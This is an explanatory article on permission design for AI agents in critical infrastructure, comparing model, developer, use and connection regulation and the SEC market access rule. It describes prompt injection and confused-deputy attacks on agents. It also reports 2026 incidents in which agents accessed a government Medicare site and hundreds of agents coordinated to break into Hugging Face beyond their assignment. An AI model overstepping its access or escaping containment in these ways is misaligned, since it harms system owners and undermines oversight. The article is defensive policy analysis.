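# Access controls and permission design for AI agents acting on critical infrastructure

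## Control systems, AI agents and permissions

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who or what may reach a system and what they may do there. It usually applies to people and ordinary programs. AI agents are a newer kind of user. They are software in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, without a person directing each step. Their access becomes a public concern when companies and public bodies connect agents to critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy.

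Each jurisdiction keeps its own list of what counts as critical infrastructure. The US list has sixteen sectors, including energy, water, transport, financial services and healthcare, and private companies own many of the systems on it. Failures can spread from one sector to the next. In its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a power company that loses the microwave link it uses to monitor its transmission network. A large generator then goes offline, the imbalance blacks out a region, and the refineries and water treatment works that depend on the grid stop too.

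The operator of such a system is the organisation that runs it. Engineers also use "operator" for the people at the screens, who are better called control-room staff when both come up. A deployment point is a place where an operator connects a model to a system the model can read or change.

### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Unlike an error in an office computer, which might corrupt a record, an error in OT can have physical effects, such as opening a valve.

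The basic unit of a control system is the control loop. In chlorine dosing at a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the chlorine in the treated water and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value, and sends a correction to an actuator, in this case a dosing pump. The sensor then measures again. These loops run continuously, with cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. Control-room staff normally change the setpoint rather than operate the pump directly, so anyone who can write to the setpoint can change the chlorine level in the tap water, within the limits engineers have built in. Some critical processes also have an independent limit or shutdown device that works regardless of what the controller or an agent does, and that an agent cannot alter.

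A utility with sites spread over a county usually supervises the individual control loops through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. A control centre requests readings from each remote site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints when needed. Railways also use SCADA. In NIST's example, the control centre monitors trains, signals and traction power, and can stop a train before it enters a flooded stretch of track.

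Engineers commonly sort this equipment by the Purdue model, which ranks devices by their distance from the physical process. The levels and AI uses below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other American and allied agencies. The waterworks examples are illustrations and do not come from CISA.

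| Level | What sits there | Example at a waterworks | AI uses on CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The chlorine sensor and the dosing pump | A source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that run one process | The controller that sets the pump's speed | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
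| 2: local supervisory | SCADA systems and control-room screens | The screen on which staff change the chlorine setpoint | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that support a whole site | The historian, a database of past sensor readings | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary office computing | Email, purchasing, accounts | Language models and agents for office work, threat detection |

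The levels also serve as a plan for separating networks. NIST advises operators to configure firewalls so that only neighbouring levels can connect, so a device at level 4 should have no direct connection to levels 2, 1 or 0. A data diode is stricter. It is hardware that lets information travel in only one direction, so readings can leave the plant but commands cannot return along the same path. OT was once separated almost by accident, because it ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols and few outside connections. Much of that separation was lost as operators moved to standard computers and networks and wanted remote access. An agent that runs among the office systems and has a tool for changing setpoints adds another connection between office and control systems, and the levels show how far down it reaches.

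### How an agent acts

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and generates text. The software around the model turns it into an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre published in 2026 with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is a function that the surrounding software will run on request, such as "search the mailbox" or "create a work order".

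An AI agent works in roughly this cycle. A person gives the agent a goal, or a trigger such as an incoming email starts it. The software passes the model the goal, any standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model generates a request to run one of the tools with particular inputs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates its next request. This repeats until the agent finishes or something stops it. An operator can place a gateway between the agent and a system. The gateway is software that checks each requested action and allows or refuses it.

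The system receiving the request must also accept it, so the agent's software presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity. The identity's permissions determine what it may then do. Each permission is a right to perform a specified action on a specified resource.

Proving identity and being authorised are separate steps, as NIST's account of an electronic door shows. A member of staff holds a card to a reader, and the door controller verifies the card. An access server then checks whether the cardholder may enter, which can depend on the room and the hour, so the door may stay locked even if the card is genuine.

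Authentication and authorisation can fail independently. If a thief copies an agent's key, the wrong party can use the agent's permissions, however sensible those permissions are. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys when organisations never change them, share one among several agents or protect them badly. If the key is safe but the operator has granted too much access, requests from the right identity can still cause damage. If a system checks an agent's rights only at start-up, the agent can keep using an approval hours after it should have lapsed. Staff in OT environments may also share credentials, as NIST points out, in which case a valid login does not show who is using it.

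The standard remedy for excessive permissions is least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. ASD's ACSC gives two everyday examples of violations: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A related rule, separation of duties, splits a sensitive action so that no single party can complete it alone. Both rules predate AI, but agents make least privilege harder to apply. The operator states a goal and the model picks the steps, so someone has to estimate in advance which permissions those steps will need.

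One of the agencies' hypothetical cases shows the risk of overestimating the access an agent needs. An organisation gives an agent write access across the file system so that it can install security patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply the patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, using permissions the insider does not have.

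### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a trusted program into using its rights on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

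Tymshare had a compiler that customers could use freely. Engineers gave it permission to write files in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could record statistics about its own use. The same directory held the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

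Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler cannot refuse every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse only the billing file, because other files in its directory are also sensitive. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra right. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer and the compiler's own special right, with no way to state which one a given request relied on. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two.

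Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, so the trick fails and the compiler needs no extra check.

An outsider can trick an agent in the same way through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that causes it to follow the outsider's instructions. ASD's ACSC describes attackers who put such text into phishing emails so that an agent monitoring the mailbox downloads malware. Web pages that the agent looks up can also carry it. In one respect the agent is more vulnerable than Hardy's compiler, which received the customer's file name as a separate input. A language model takes in its operator's instructions, a stranger's email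 and the output of a tool as one run of text, and any part of it can influence the next request. The outsider needs no account or stolen key, and may only have to send an email.

The agencies also describe a full version, again hypothetical. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Identity checks pass because the requests do come from the agent, and permission checks pass because the agent holds the permissions. The logs look normal for the same reason, which delays detection. Least privilege would have reduced the loss by leaving the agent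 with fewer permissions to misuse, but the attacker could still have exploited the ones that remained.

### Where infrastructure operators use AI now

Infrastructure engineers have used machine learning for many years, mostly in predictive models that estimate a quantity or flag an anomaly from sensor data. CISA and its partners place these models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. Their list includes both established and potential uses, so it doesn't show how common each one is. Equipment makers also build AI into their devices, such as models that predict grid frequency. Some of these devices may need an internet connection to function, so an operator can acquire both an AI system and a new outside connection through a routine equipment purchase.

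News reports from 2026 describe similar uses. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit limit wider use. One expert in the article thinks most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read or done, or why. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service.

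Regulators lack a full account of how utilities use AI. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a comparable review in October, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They want details of each system and its human oversight. Attorney General William Tong says his office knows that utilities in the state use AI, but the extent is not public.

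There is less evidence about agents in particular. ASD's ACSC and its partners write that agentic systems increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but they name no deployment and give no figure. Duke Energy, a large American electricity company, is one named example. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, its engineers use agents from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, on the studies that power plants and other projects must go through before they can connect to the grid. At the end of 2025, more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting for a connection in the United States, and projects that entered operation that year had spent a median of more than five years in the process. The agents prepare data and run parts of the study, conventional physics-based software does the modelling,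 and engineers make the final decisions. AWS, which sells the agents, says that data preparation has fallen from about two weeks to hours. On this description, the agents do planning work, and their errors would affect the grid only if an engineer accepted them.

Work closer to the control room is still research. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Energy Department laboratory, is testing AWS tools in its own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tools would help control-room staff make fast decisions, such as how to cut power during a wildfire. They combine machine learning's pattern recognition with built-in knowledge of the physics, partly because language models on their own make things up. The Energy Department is also paying for agents directly. The 278 research projects it announced in July 2026 include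 the Electric Power Research Institute's "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine". POWER magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* describes this project as aimed at distribution systems, the local networks that carry electricity to customers.

### An invented example: the water utility's agent

The following case is invented, and no real utility or incident stands behind it. A water utility draws from a river, treats the water with chlorine and pumps it to a town. It wants an AI agent to help keep the treatment works running and supplied. The agent could hold five permissions:

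- (a) read the sensor history;
- (b) read suppliers' emails;
- (c) create maintenance work orders;
- (d) change the chlorine setpoint;
- (e) send messages outside the utility.

Each needs a tool on the agent's side and a credential that the other system accepts. In the Purdue model, the sensor history is in the historian at level 3, and the emails and outgoing messages are on the business network at levels 4 and 5. Work orders are in a maintenance system, which in this utility is also on the business network. The setpoint is at level 2, one level above the controller that runs the dosing pump.

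On an ordinary day, the sensor history shows that a dosing pump is drawing a little more current each week, and a supplier writes that the replacement will arrive ten days late. The agent creates a work order to service the old pump and emails the supplier to confirm the new date. This work takes permissions (a), (b), (c) and (e). Permission (d) is the only one of the five that acts directly on the water. The agent would use it after a storm, for example, when dirty river water uses up the chlorine faster and the agent raises the setpoint to compensate.

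## Regulating the model, the developer, the use or the connection

Suppose the water utility's agent sets the chlorine target far too high. Lawmakers could try to prevent this by regulating the model the agent runs on, the company that developed the model, the use of AI in water treatment, or the connection through which the agent changes the target. Their choice determines who must act before anything goes wrong and what a government inspector can examine.

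| Target | What triggers a duty | Who bears it | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A model passes a threshold, such as the computing power its training took or a score on a test of dangerous abilities | The company that trains or releases it | Training records, test results, the safety plan |
| The developer | A company passes a threshold, such as yearly spending on AI research | That company, for its AI work as a whole | Accounts, security, staff vetting, how it uses its own unreleased models |
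| The use | Someone uses AI for a listed purpose, such as deciding on loans or treating water | Mainly the organisation that uses it, sometimes the seller and developer too | Risk plans, impact assessments, records of decisions |
| The connection | Someone gives an agent a listed kind of permission on a listed system | The operator that grants the permission | Accounts and their permissions, gateway logs, whether the system refuses a forbidden request |

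Proposals can mix these approaches. A law could, for example, use model size to decide which companies it covers and then regulate everything risky that those companies do.

### The model

A government can license models, requiring developers to get approval before release, much as drug companies do. It can also impose duties on the developers of every model above a threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, vetoed in California in September 2024, took the second approach. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million. The attorney general could have sought damages from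 a developer whose failure to comply caused such harm.

A threshold can also be based on the dangerous ability itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance, according to a 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams by Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant on AI adoption.

Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, argued for rules on AI models in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (transcript on openparliament.ca). He said a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT has countless applications, from health care to space exploration, so regulating each one separately would be "whac-a-mole". He considers the model "irreducibly" the source of more extreme risks, such as those from general-purpose models that are highly aware of their context, so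 the rules for those risks have to apply to the model. He wants rules on applications for other risks and thinks the two approaches complement each other.

The United States has moved away from licensing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that some Trump administration officials had publicly compared their planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs. In late May 2026, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for an AI executive order after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the order overnight. Even that draft ruled out mandatory licensing.

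President Trump signed the final version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies must develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattack and defence, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, according to WKNO's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Under section 3(c), the scheme does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

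That clause only limits how officials may read one section of the order, so Congress could still pass a licensing law. The clause also covers only making and releasing models, not connecting them to a power station or a waterworks, so a permit for connections would be a separate legal question. Elsewhere, the order promotes access to the most capable models by requiring CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

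Ball and Ramakrishnan object to model thresholds partly because they think training compute is a poor proxy for danger. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released shortly after the SB 1047 veto. It does better on many tasks when it has more computing time for each question, which a count of training operations leaves out. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and maths and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Developers can also run hundreds of small models in parallel. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the computing power that a developer spends on generating training data, on runs that fail halfway, or on a model that keeps learning after release.

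A rule that named dangerous abilities would avoid the proxy, but it would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring legal duties.

At the waterworks, a model far below any frontier threshold could overdose the town's water by entering one wrong number in one field. This could happen by mistake or because of a prompt injection, if the operator had given the model permission (d), the right to change the setpoint.

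### The developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on the relevant AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop the most advanced, or frontier, systems. The list of frontier companies and the amounts they spend change more slowly than the models do, and legislators without technical training can follow them.

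Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A failure in a bank's processes, however, can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring. Rules on the company can also cover risks that have little to do with any single model, such as a stolen algorithm, an employee who sabotages safety systems, or a powerful model that the company uses internally and never releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify what duties the rules should impose. The options range from requiring developers to regularly disclose any dangerous new capabilities they find to government oversight like that of nuclear plants, with operating licences and constant inspection.

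They point out that courts and banking regulators already have tests for treating related companies as one, which could stop a company from splitting itself up to stay under the spending line. Their answer is weaker if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models from smaller developers. In that case, they think their approach would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they recommend a massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

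One of their arguments also supports rules on connections. They write that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model, and they expect the frontier companies to build and control most of those systems. That is less likely for infrastructure, where the utility or its contractor issues the agent's credential, sets up the gateway and decides which setpoints the controller will accept. If the utility runs a downloaded copy of a model, the developer may not even know the utility is using it.

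### The use

Supporters of use rules would regulate what people do with models rather than the models themselves. John deVadoss made this case in IEEE Spectrum in 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a phisher's, but an email provider can filter the result.

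*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a student proposal from Dartmouth College by Verma, Salha and colleagues, proposes a federal agency based on this principle. Companies could develop AI without approval but would need a certificate to deploy it. Low-risk systems would have to meet transparency requirements, higher-impact systems would need audits and human oversight, and a board of experts would review the systems with the highest impact. The proposal is inconsistent about the board's workload, because another passage has the board evaluate every system before certification.

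Texas came closer to an actual law with HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer who advertises a job on social media might need an impact assessment for the post, because an algorithm picks who sees it. They also object that users can't usually detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and that lawmakers can't foresee most uses of a general-purpose system.

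Rules on use work better for infrastructure than for the job market because the purposes are easier to list, such as treating water, balancing a grid or routing trains. But it is hard to tell from a purpose what the software can do. Two utilities could each register an agent for "treatment support" when one agent only reads the sensor history and the other changes the setpoint. A third utility might register an office assistant for email and never notice that its login also works on a control-room screen. A regulator who looked only at declared uses would treat the first two agents alike and ignore the third.

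### The connection

A connection rule sets safeguards according to what an agent can do, and Tsipursky argues that Congress should tie safeguards to an agent's authority in this way. Under his proposal, a program that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to live systems, run code, buy things, change infrastructure or communicate with outside systems on its own would need isolated environments, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, strict logging, rate limits and a reliable way to shut it down. Tsipursky, who earns his living by helping organisations adopt AI, expects such rules to speed up adoption by increasing trust.

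An opinion article in *PJ Media*, a conservative outlet, recommends much the same controls from the opposite political side. The writer compares agents with employees, noting that a payroll clerk doesn't need access to the engineering systems, and extends the principle to hospitals, banks and utilities. But the writer praises the June order for rejecting mandatory licensing and wants businesses to adopt the controls themselves, while Tsipursky wants Congress to require them.

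The case for regulating connections starts from a fact that Harris raised in Canada, that one model serves countless purposes. The same model might answer a utility's billing queries and adjust the chlorine in its water. An official who approved or refused that model would have to judge it by the worst thing anyone might connect it to, which would burden the billing use, or by its typical use, which would overlook the chlorine. An official who reviewed connections could ignore billing and examine permission (d). Harris draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, because he is concerned with risks that are present whatever the application.

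Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, can run the model with enough computers. Some developers publish their weights, and others could have them stolen. A regulator can't recall a file that thousands of people hold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that restrictions on possessing powerful models would work without intensive cooperation between countries. The town's dosing pump, by contrast, exists in one place, and having the weights doesn't give anyone access to it. A thief can copy the agent's key, but the utility can cancel it and issue a new one.

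One option is to regulate infrastructure operators, which are easy to locate. Many of them already answer to a regulator with powers of inspection. In financial markets, for instance, the rules already require the firm that provides access to check automated orders. There are fewer operators than people and businesses that use AI, but far more operators than frontier developers. The operators that the June order singles out for help, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, are also the least likely to have a specialist who can set up an agent's permissions. Governments also disagree about which operators count as critical infrastructure.

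Finally, permissions are easier to inspect than intelligence. Tsipursky notes that a system either can or cannot reach a protected database, whereas developers could spend years debating whether one has reached human level. At the waterworks, an inspector who doesn't know how the model works could still ask for the list of accounts that can write to the setpoint, log in with the agent's credential on a test system and request a dangerous dose. If the system accepts the request, the utility fails the inspection.

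This check has limits. If staff share logins, the list of accounts won't show who is using each one. An agent without permission (d) can still influence the dose by writing a misleading work order that a member of staff acts on. The list also shows only the access the operator meant to allow, and a skilled intruder may be able to reach more. A Cloud Security Alliance survey from April 2026, cited by PJ Media, found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. That figure could include both agents whose owners carelessly gave them too much access and agents that got past a control, and tighter permissions would mainly help with the first group.

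### Agents that nobody connected

The strongest objection to a connection rule is that agents have already broken into systems that nobody connected them to, as happened in two 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

On 19 June, Australian time, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the company had assigned the task as an internal test of the agent's abilities, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament, records what followed. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a public website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme,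 which the agency Services Australia runs. There it obtained both public and non-public files, read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

Services Australia had given this agent no more access than any visitor to the website gets, and the agent used no private account or password. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. These findings are the company's own, although the Australian government has also stated that the agent did not access individual medical data. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said "our models took actions we did not intend" and that the activity had involved several Australian government websites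 and services.

OpenAI and the government were both slow to discover the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for the delay and wanted investigators to find out why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

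In July a larger group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Tsipursky's summary of the investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. Hundreds of them shared discoveries and divided up the work through an unauthorised message board. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but went ahead, and no person approved it or directed the steps. According to METR's August 2026 report, the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI was supposed to be keeping them isolated. About 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack. As with the Medicare site, the agents reached systems outside their assignment without the owner's invitation.

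A permission rule for infrastructure operators would not have helped in either case. Services Australia had never deployed the agent, so it had no agent account to restrict and no gateway log to read. Likewise, the waterworks could limit its own agent to reading the sensor history and still lose control of the setpoint to someone else's agent.

The two incidents are good evidence that agents will cross a boundary in pursuit of a task, but weaker evidence that they could cross the boundaries around a well-separated plant. Neither involved physical equipment. The Medicare site was an older service that faced the public internet, and Hugging Face is a technology company with many outside users. A dosing controller behind several layers of firewalls is harder to reach, although many plants are no longer well separated.

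The incidents also show a gap in some kinds of model regulation. Both agents were inside OpenAI, and at least the Hugging Face agents used an unreleased model. A licence required only before release would not have applied to them, and neither would the 30-day review in the June order, which takes place before release to trusted partners. Rules that cover training and internal testing would have applied. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan had already listed powerful internal deployments among the things that a company-wide regime should cover and a model rule might miss.

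A broader connection rule could also address part of the problem. The powers Tsipursky would regulate include network access and the ability to run code, which a developer grants whenever it sets up a test. A rule could require developers to restrict where a test agent can connect and to log what it does there. But the duty would then fall on the AI company instead of the water utility, and the rule would cover computers that nobody lists as critical infrastructure.

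### Withstanding uninvited agents

Supporters of connection rules reply that infrastructure must withstand uninvited agents in any case. Human intruders have attacked public systems for decades. The weakness in the Medicare site existed before the agent found it, and a person could have found it too. Closing such weaknesses protects against criminals, foreign governments and wayward agents, whichever company or country the model came from. At the waterworks, a device that blocks any dose above a safe limit works no matter who sent the command. The June order takes a similar approach in its sections on hardening government systems and on a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

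This is a good reason to strengthen infrastructure, but it gives up the main advantage of regulating the connection. When an operator invites an agent, the operator sets the limits, and the model's ability matters less because a well-built system refuses forbidden requests however capable the agent is. The outcome with an uninvited agent depends on whether it can find gaps in the defences. Developers can raise that ability with each new model, and a utility can neither measure it nor slow its growth. In April 2026 Anthropic, another AI developer, limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software, WKNO reports.

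Repairs also take time. After the Medicare incident, Australia's Home Affairs department ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find configuration weaknesses that agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. That deadline is roughly nine months after the breach, and it covers only identifying the weak systems, not fixing or replacing them. A review of up to 30 days before a model's release therefore gives defenders very little time, and a longer delay for the most capable models would give them more. Defenders can use the delay well only if they get access to the same models, which the June order's trusted-partner scheme would provide.

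The developer is also sometimes the only party that knows an incident has happened. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching its own records, while Services Australia learned of it from an email. A duty to report such incidents promptly therefore has to bind developers, not only operators.

None of this makes a general licence for models necessary, but it does support requiring the companies that build and test the most capable models to measure how well a model can break into systems, contain it during tests and report escapes. Criminals with copied models will not comply, and developers abroad may be out of reach. Harris's view that model rules and application rules complement each other fits this evidence better than the view that regulators should choose between them.

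Australia's government has proposed measures covering both AI developers and its own systems. Its planned AI standards legislation, which Information Age expects in 2027, would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly disclose rogue behaviour. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The stocktake covers the government's own weak systems, which iTnews describes as old systems that an intruder could exploit. Neither measure, as iTnews describes them, limits the permissions that an infrastructure operator may give its own AI agents.

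## Controls at the gate in financial markets

Since 2010, the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has required any firm that gives others access to an exchange to check every order before it goes through. The rule does not require trading software to be licensed. Brokers must apply the same kinds of check to orders typed by a person and orders from an algorithm whose owner keeps its workings secret.

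### Naked access

Only a registered broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, can be a member of a US exchange. Everyone else has to go through a member, and their orders carry that broker's identification code. As trading sped up, hedge funds and other large customers wanted to send orders under a broker's code without the delay of passing through the broker's computers. Some brokers agreed, sometimes without applying any checks, an arrangement traders called "naked" access. The broker was still legally responsible for every order under its code, including orders it didn't know about.

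The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the rule, gives an example of the danger. Algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second. At that rate, an algorithm that malfunctioned and repeated an order for 300 shares at $20 for two minutes before anyone noticed would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US markets fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered, the SEC also worried that a price shock from a computer or human error could spread through connected markets just as quickly.

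### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, applies to any broker or dealer that can trade directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers. When a private venue admits customers who aren't brokers, the rule applies to the broker that runs the venue. It places no duties on those customers or on the people who write their software.

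Some commenters wanted the SEC to limit its rule to naked access and exempt ordinary brokerage and firms' own trading. The SEC refused because a malfunction or typing error can happen in any of the three. The 2012 accident at Knight Capital involved a broker's own software, so the narrower rule would not have covered it.

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the broker to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself. Its systems must reject any order that would exceed these limits, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The SEC's example of a typing error is an order for 2,000 shares at $2.00 entered as 2 shares at $2,000.

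The broker has to count each order when it sends it, whether or not it results in a trade. Some strategies place many orders and complete few, so the SEC lets a broker discount unfilled orders based on how likely they are to trade, provided it keeps checking its estimates. If a customer trades on five exchanges and the broker splits the customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each, the broker can't move unused credit from one exchange to another.

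The broker's systems must also block orders in securities that the customer may not trade, and restrict access to people and accounts that the broker has approved in advance. The SEC expects brokers to vet those people, verify their identities and keep the equipment physically secure. Surveillance staff must receive a report of each trade immediately.

The SEC did not set a number for any of these limits. It requires controls that are "reasonably designed" for the broker's business, so a firm with retail customers can choose different limits from one that serves high-speed traders. This lets one rule cover very different firms, but each firm is the first to judge whether its own controls are good enough.

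The broker must have "direct and exclusive" control over the checks. Only the broker may adjust them, and its staff must be able to monitor them in real time. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of the checks would in effect be policing itself. Some commenters argued that a customer's technology could be just as effective as a broker's, and one warned that delays from an independent system could ruin some trading businesses, but the SEC kept the requirement. A broker may use software from an independent vendor, an exchange or another broker, but not software that the customer or its affiliates control. It must also examine the software it buys rather than rely only on the vendor's assurance.

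The one exception applies when a customer is itself a registered broker and knows the end customer better. The first broker may then assign it certain legal checks by written contract, such as whether an investment suits the end customer, but remains responsible for those checks. Any customer may add stricter limits of its own.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work and keep a record of the review. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule. Some commenters called this a costly burden or suggested that another officer or an outside firm should sign, but the SEC wanted the most senior manager to be accountable for the controls.

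The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *Title 17* (2026). The SEC has proposed conforming amendments to the rule as part of a wider rollback of trading rules, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Brokers had to comply with the SEC's Market Access Rule from 14 July 2011, with an extension to 30 November for some requirements. Knight Capital's chief executive signed the yearly certification in March 2012. That August the firm, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains how it happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

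Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg placed small orders until a counter showed that the original order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg, which, if it ran, would now keep placing orders after the original order was complete.

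In July 2012 Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the programme began on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the switch turned on Power Peg. The router sent millions of orders into the market in response to 212 small customer orders, resulting in about 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed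 to price moves of over 5%.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Once trading went wrong, engineers looked for the fault while the router stayed connected. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

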